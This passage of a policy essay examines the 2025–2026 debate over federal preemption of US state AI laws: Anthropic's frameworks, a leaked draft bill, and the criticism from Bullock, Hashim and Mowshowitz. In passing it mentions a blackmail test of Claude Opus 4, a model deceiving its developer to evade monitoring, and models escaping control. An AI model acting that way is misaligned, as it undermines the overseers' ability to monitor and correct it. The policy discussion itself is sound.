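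Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that the real risk was selling China advanced American chips that it could not make itself. He added that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. He may be right that chips matter more, but state laws could still do harm. His better point was that SB 53 applies only to the largest companies.

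In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, Richards (2025), a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, rejected the idea that state regulation holds technology back. He told the same subcommittee that people adopt technology when they trust it, and that without state privacy and security laws Americans would still be afraid to give out their card details online. The growth of the internet shows that an industry can flourish while states regulate it, but not that the regulation caused the growth. Wide domestic adoption also does not mean that a country has the most capable models.

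### The precedent of the early internet

Thierer credits American dominance in digital technology to bipartisan decisions in the 1990s that let the technology be "born free". Of the laws he cites, the Internet Tax Freedom Act is most like the moratorium. It restricted the states while an industry was young, and the industry thrived. Supporters of the moratorium could reasonably say they were asking for a similar pause.

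But a state that may not levy a tax loses only revenue, which it can estimate in advance and start collecting again when the pause ends. If a state may not enforce a safety law, people may be hurt in the meantime, and a later law cannot undo their injuries. Congress also knew fairly well what a discriminatory internet tax was, whereas nobody in 2025 could have listed the AI harms that states might want to address by 2035.

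Another precedent supports the same distinction. In 1978 Congress reduced federal regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, thinks this kind of deregulation can be sensible. But the 1978 law left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing. It also followed decades of experience and a deliberate decision that neither the states nor the federal government should control fares. According to Bullock, most supporters of the moratorium had not decided that AI should go unregulated at both levels, and said that a federal framework would come later.

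State law also applied to the early internet. Richards lists rules that began in the states, including duties to notify people of data breaches, mandatory privacy policies for online businesses, and limits on facial recognition without consent. A ban on state internet laws as broad as the moratorium would have blocked them. The 1990s are therefore a precedent for limiting state taxes while letting states regulate.

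### The objections to Anthropic's position

Chilson pointed to the audits and criminal penalties in state bills and concluded that Amodei had misdescribed the choice. In remarks quoted by Reason, he said the real debate was between a "transparency-only federal floor" and "intrusive state regimes". Later events partly support his view. SB 53 did not require audits, but the Illinois bill does, and Tennessee added a criminal penalty for training certain chatbots. By then Anthropic itself wanted independent testing.

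His own description was no more accurate, because the moratorium included no federal floor. A floor would not have spared companies the audits either, since states could still have required more. Chilson needed a ceiling on what states could require, and a ceiling combined with a federal transparency rule is fairly close to what Amodei proposed.

Mittelsteadt, the Cato critic of the blackmail test, told Reason that national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go". He feared that in the interim, fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and might "actually make models less legible". He presumably meant that companies would be harder to compare if each state demanded its own tests and formats. So far states have mostly copied one another's frontier rules, but the danger grows with every state that passes such a law, and Anthropic has encouraged more of them to do so.

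The most personal objection was about Anthropic's motive. Reason argued that the head of an established company who asks for regulation deserves suspicion, and that Amodei's plan would shield Anthropic from competition. On 14 October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is meant to control. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

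Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption to protect start-ups. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

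One version of the charge fails because SB 53 exempts small companies from publishing a framework and from its fines. Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" also fails. States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024, before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and nearly half of the laws that MultiState counted in 2025 concerned deepfakes, which Anthropic's proposal did not cover.

But Anthropic's serious rivals are other frontier developers, not the start-ups that buy Claude, and a revenue threshold doesn't exempt a rival large enough to cross it. Anthropic's July proposal had a lower revenue threshold than SB 53, and its spending threshold would have covered the well-funded newcomers most likely to challenge Anthropic. Many of these rivals would have had to change more than Anthropic did. Engine also argues that rules for the largest models affect the start-ups that build on them. It doesn't explain how, but the rules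 could plausibly lead to higher prices and stricter terms of use.

The thresholds could therefore give Anthropic a competitive advantage, but this does not show that Anthropic sought one. The behaviour of its larger rivals is some evidence against that theory. Microsoft and Meta would have had less reason to make the moratorium a priority if disclosure rules reliably protected established companies.

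### The case for state action and the conditions for preemption

Richards made the broadest case for leaving the states alone. He argued that AI is changing too quickly for Congress to define it well in a single law, and that states must be free to fill any gaps Congress leaves. He cited Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent, which praised the freedom of a single state to "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". Frazier cites the same passage for the opposite conclusion, stressing its last words because a state's experiment on the training of a national model does carry risk for the rest of the country. Richards's testimony has no direct answer to this. His warning that a ban on state AI laws could cover nearly everything people do with a computer fits the moratorium, but applies much less to a law that preempts only state rules for frontier developers.

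In Fu and Phillips-Robins's more measured account of the history, Congress has usually preempted state technology laws to prevent conflicts, restrain an outlier state or use federal expertise, and has rarely done so without a federal rule to replace them. Its timing has often depended on what states did. California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and manufacturers began asking for a national standard only when New York and Pennsylvania considered limits of their own. Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but allowed California to seek permission for stricter ones.

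For AI, they find the case for federal control strongest in model development, and they call transparency a sensible place to begin. They also warn companies not to assume that federal control would be lighter. Critics have long blamed two federal regulators, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for slowing innovation.

Bullock, who writes for LawAI, agrees that frontier development would ideally be a mainly federal matter, and he sets four conditions for preempting state laws on AI:

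- The preemption should be about as wide as the federal policy that comes with it. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers could replace those parts of SB 53, but it should not also remove state laws on self-driving cars.
- It should cover fairly narrow and well-understood kinds of state law.
- If Congress wants an area to have no regulation at all, it should decide that specifically.
- The arrangement should leave room for Congress and the states to adjust it as they learn.

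On the last point, he thinks even three years may be too long, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

Frazier's draft bill partly meets these conditions. It would preempt state rules on the development and distribution of models for three years, let states apply for waivers, and preserve their laws on the use of AI. But its list of purposes includes no federal safety duty for developers, so it would remove state protections first and leave the replacement to a later Congress. Bullock objects to that order on political as well as legal grounds. The industry wants preemption more than anything else from Congress, and once it gets that, legislators who want safety rules have much less to offer in exchange.

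## Anthropic's 2026 federal proposals and what they would do to state laws

### Preemption after the Senate vote

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. According to Bullock, congressional Republicans began a last-minute attempt on 20 November 2025 to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They had not published a text when he wrote, but he suspected that it would resemble the moratorium. Congress passed the bill without preemption. In December, Trump issued an order creating a task force to sue states.

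An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration could also pressure state legislators. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, sponsored a bill on frontier AI. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator and will join the senate.

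On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered a federal rule in exchange. One safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

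Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. Congress had not passed it by the end of November, when *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal AI legislation as largely stalled. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress and want stricter rules. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill they pass has to survive a presidential veto. Trump's administration favours light regulation.

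### Why Anthropic asked for more than transparency

Six days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, The American Bazaar reported. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework describes what such a law should contain.

Amodei explained the change in an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Disclosure was a way to collect evidence first. By mid-2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to the essay, the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. "It is time to go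 beyond transparency," Amodei wrote. He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory tests and government power to block or reverse a model's release.

This is roughly the sequence he had predicted in 2025, when he said that Congress would learn from disclosures whether to do more. But Congress had not passed even the disclosure rule by the time he thought it inadequate. His change of mind also shows a risk in his earlier plan. If Congress had enacted a transparency standard in 2025 and let it supersede state laws on frontier safety, the states would have been held to a rule he no longer thought was enough, and Illinois might have been unable to add its outside audits a year later.

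### What the framework would require

The 2026 framework would apply to fewer companies than the 2025 proposal. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year, all of it from AI, and spends $700 million on research and capital investment combined. It would have met the 2025 size threshold, for which Anthropic gave $100 million in revenue as an example. But it would meet neither the revenue nor the research spending threshold for 2026, so it would have no duties under the framework however much computing power it used.

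Raising the revenue figure partly answers the complaint that Anthropic wanted to burden its challengers. It also means a medium-sized company could build a dangerous model without having to test it. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. It proposed that a government agency review the criteria every year, and suggested that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on a model's capabilities.

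Covered developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Compared with the 2025 list, this one adds cyber operations and drops chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and system cards. They would also have to publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months, covering any model they used only internally if it was substantially riskier than those they sold. This would address much of the problem of system cards being due only at release. Developers would have 15 days to tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that injured someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring would also count if this materially increased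 the risk of catastrophe, but not if it happened in a test designed to provoke deception. The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 would therefore probably not have been reportable.

The largest addition is independent evaluation. Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. It would also judge whether the redactions were justified, which the 2025 proposal had left open. Anthropic admitted that too few qualified evaluators existed and that developers might look for a lenient one. It suggested that the government set standards, explore licensing, rate the evaluators, and assign the best of them to developers at random.

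Anthropic was less definite about how to block a model, and offered legislators several options. In one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports or evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. If the agency could not rely on its own assessment, the government would depend heavily on evaluators the developers had chosen, so the rules on who may be an evaluator are important.

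### The conditions for overriding state law

Anthropic set two conditions for preemption. Congress would first have to pass a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". It could then override state law only on the functions the federal law covered, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. People could still sue under state law, and obeying the federal rules would not give a company immunity.

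This would still limit state laws, but narrowly by the standards of the debate. A state could not demand stricter catastrophic-risk tests than Congress did, but it could freely regulate chatbots, deepfakes or hiring software. The first condition is hard to apply because Anthropic listed several possible blocking powers instead of recommending one. If Congress picked the mildest, it could say it had followed the framework, while a state could argue that the federal law did not match the "strongest measures". The Obernolte–Trahan draft apparently failed the condition in any case, since Anthropic said the blocking power it wanted went beyond existing proposals in Congress.

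Anthropic said states should keep full authority to legislate until Congress passed such a law, and it continued to support state bills. It had supported SB 315, the Illinois audit bill, and also backed a stronger bill in Massachusetts, where it disagreed with Google and OpenAI.

### The draft bill leaked in October 2026

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft, dated 29 September, was unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, cautioned that the text never mentioned Anthropic and that he could not confirm who wrote it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs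 team, confirmed that the draft was the company's when he publicly defended it.

The draft would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and model evaluation. That would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported. States would have kept their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection, civil rights and how companies use AI. Colorado's rules on automated decisions and Tennessee's law protecting people's voices would probably have survived, so the draft was far narrower than the moratorium. But it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

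In place of the state rules, the draft would have required outside evaluators to examine the most powerful models every 180 days. The evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but certified their own qualifications. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the department.

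To stop the developer, the Commerce Department would then have had to petition a federal court in Washington and show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, and it had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and could have suspended the model for an initial 45 days.

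The draft also gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers this indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance quickly. Because the draft would have overridden state frontier laws, only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Amodei had objected to the moratorium in 2025 for a similar reason, arguing that nobody could foresee what AI would be like ten years later.

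Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which overrides roughly the same state laws. He found the FRONTIER Act stronger on evaluators, because it doesn't let them simply certify themselves, and on blocking dangerous models. It also doesn't bar states from suspending a model. He thought Anthropic's draft was better on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on the risks of automated AI research. These advantages don't make up for weak evaluators, because the government would rely on the evaluators to find out whether a developer was meeting its duties.

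The draft was also weaker than the framework Anthropic proposed in June. In June, Anthropic had suggested licensing, ratings and random assignment to keep evaluators honest, and an agency able to update the criteria every year. It had also listed unfinished evaluations as possible grounds for blocking a model, whereas the draft allowed this only if a catastrophe was imminent. The draft's use of a court order was consistent with the June proposals, which included going to court as an option. But Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only in return for a regime at least as strong as its framework, and the draft it gave congressional offices would override state law in return for a weaker one.

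### The critics and Cimino's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson first described the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). AI safety advocates, who might have been the company's natural allies, were its harshest critics. Bullock predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This is plausible because the developer would choose and pay the evaluator, and evaluators known to be strict could lose customers. The ban on paying for a particular result would not prevent this competition.

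Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make it even harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. He also pointed out that the judge would be required to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not required to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. This omission would have given a judge a reason to refuse an order even after the government had proved its case, though it may matter less than it seems because the government would first have had to prove an imminent catastrophe.

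Cimino replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his statement. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared such a version with a few of them. He said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only with "a very strong federal standard". That position is in some tension with Amodei's op-ed, whose proposal would have let a disclosure rule supersede state laws.

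Cimino conceded that the preemption wording needed to change and said Anthropic would make it clearer that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He still thought common federal standards made sense for disclosing test results and reporting incidents. He added that Anthropic included preemption partly because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass AI rules that do not limit regulation somewhere. Bullock had warned a year earlier that preemption was the main concession safety advocates could offer. By offering it in return for a weak regime, Anthropic risked making it harder for others to get stronger rules in exchange.

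Cimino defended the court order as protection against abuse of a substantial power. He compared it to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers, and said the bar should not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wanted the same for AI, so that the government could stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone. His point is strong for a model that might escape or help someone make a biological weapon, but weaker as an answer to the fear of abuse. Mowshowitz himself complained that the government's improvised action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model had already done lasting damage. A short emergency order followed by a quick hearing would address both concerns better than the draft did.

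Cimino, who was willing to reconsider the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties, also pointed out that they came from California law. But California uses those figures to decide which risks a developer must plan for and report, while the draft used them to decide when a court could stop a model. A high threshold does much more harm when it restricts courts.

Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration. The company had reason to worry about one, and the draft's safeguards are consistent with that motive, but also with a sincere fear of government overreach, which Anthropic had expressed in June. Neither explanation accounts for the self-certified evaluators, which would have protected developers from scrutiny without restraining the government in any obvious way.

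### Amodei's position at the end of 2026

On 30 November, Amodei published a new outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to slow the most advanced development when safety lags behind. The proposed powers went well beyond those in the draft. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that a government agency could block a company from training a model as well as from releasing it.

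Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be primarily a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. This was a change from his 2025 op-ed and Anthropic's June framework, which had both accepted some form of federal ceiling. With a true floor, California could keep SB 53 and Illinois could keep its audits even if Congress required less. But "primarily" and "most" allow exceptions, and Cimino's remarks suggest that these might include disclosure and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53.

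In early December Amodei defended Anthropic's record in an X post replying to an advocate of strong AI safeguards who had criticised the company. The Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026) reprints the post in translation. Amodei promised that Anthropic would support all five elements, with federal preemption mainly as a floor. He admitted that the leaked text should not have looked like a complete bill and that its preemption clauses were too broad. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he had not read the leaked text himself. He said his team had gone beyond its task.

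Amodei had not read the draft, so it is poor evidence of what he personally wanted. But congressional staff received it from Anthropic's lobbyists and had no reason to think the company's chief executive disagreed, which makes it good evidence of what Anthropic was asking for. Amodei's account also differs in emphasis from that of Cimino, who had presented the text as a faithful translation of the framework.

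A federal standard that states can exceed will be harder to get through Congress than one they can't, for the reason Cimino gave. The FRONTIER Act has stronger rules on evaluators than Anthropic's draft, but it overrides the state laws that Amodei now wants to preserve. Amodei said that Anthropic would support bills that fit its principles or press for changes to those that did not, and that he would join the lobbying in the coming months.
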